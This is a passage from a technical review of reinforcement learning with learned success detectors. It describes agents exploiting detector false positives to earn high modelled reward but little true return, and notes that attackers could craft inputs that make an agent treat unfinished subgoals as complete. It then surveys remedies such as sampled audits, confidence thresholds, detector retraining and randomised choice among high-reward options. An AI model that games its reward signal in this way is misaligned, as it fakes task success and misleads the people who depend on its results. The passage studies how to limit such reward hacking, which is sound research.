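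In DrawerWorld, the policy trained on directly predicted rewards earned a high return under its own reward model but almost no true return, which is the failure described in the theory. In GeoGrid, the direct predictor failed differently, giving almost no reward for most behaviour, probably because the data contained few successes.

Li and colleagues report no such collapse with learned labels. The computed rewards were nearly perfect in GeoGrid, and in every task, increasing them also increased the true return. The red box is a good test because the agent gets a reward at every step where the detector classifies the box as lifted. A position wrongly classified as a lift would have earned rewards for the rest of the episode, but the agent actually held the box up.

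However, the detectors' inputs were clean images or exact positions, which nearly always contained the information needed for a correct label. A forward-facing camera, by contrast, can't capture a traffic light behind the car. Li and colleagues warn that wrong labels could lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could design inputs that make the agent treat an unfinished subgoal as complete.

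They also used reward shaping, with potentials learned from the same data, but did not discount the next potential. Omitting the discount removes the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy, but they found that it worked significantly better in all cases.

### Ways to limit false rewards

The most direct remedy is to check success independently of the detector. Prob-IRM already assumes such a check, since its agent always knows how an episode truly ended. That outcome determines the true reward, so a designer who accepts this assumption could train the policy on true rewards and keep the belief as an input, which the published algorithm does not do.

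When checking every reported success is impractical, a designer can check a sample. If 20% of the successes that the detector reports are false, checking 14 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false report. The designer could also discourage the agent from exploiting the detector by checking one reported success in ten and giving a reward of −10 for each false one found. A false delivery would then earn $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$ on average, but large, infrequent penalties make learning less stable.

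Another option is to give a reward only when the detector is more confident. *VLAW* (2026), which improves a robot policy and a model of its environment together, uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no, the vision-language model accepted too many failures. Counting an attempt as successful only if "yes" had a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives, in a comparison with human judgements of 40 attempts. The sample is small, and the comparison did not measure how the threshold affects the policy. Huang and colleagues similarly replaced graded similarity scores with a yes-or-no reward, added a term that discourages overfitting to noisy signals, and report significantly better learning.

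A strict threshold can't remove errors that the detector makes with high confidence, and it can also reject every real event, as the 0.9 cut-off did in Parac and colleagues' coffee task.

The designer can also retrain the detector on the policy's own episodes. A policy that exploits an error triggers it often, so the new data will contain many examples of it. The new labels have to come from another source, because the detector's own labels would repeat its mistakes. The policy may then find another error, so one round of retraining may not be enough. Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments retrained some detectors, but they don't test whether retraining fixes exploited errors, because with true rewards the policy had no incentive to seek out false positives. Ground-Compose-Reinforce kept its detector fixed.

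Everitt and colleagues investigate a remedy that does not require a better detector, in which the agent chooses at random among options with high observed reward instead of always seeking the highest. This can work when genuine options far outnumber corrupt ones. If 95 of 100 high-reward states are genuine, a random choice is right 95% of the time, while an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may pick one of the five corrupt states. The remedy would help little in OfficeWorld, where there is only one real office and a faulty detector may report several.
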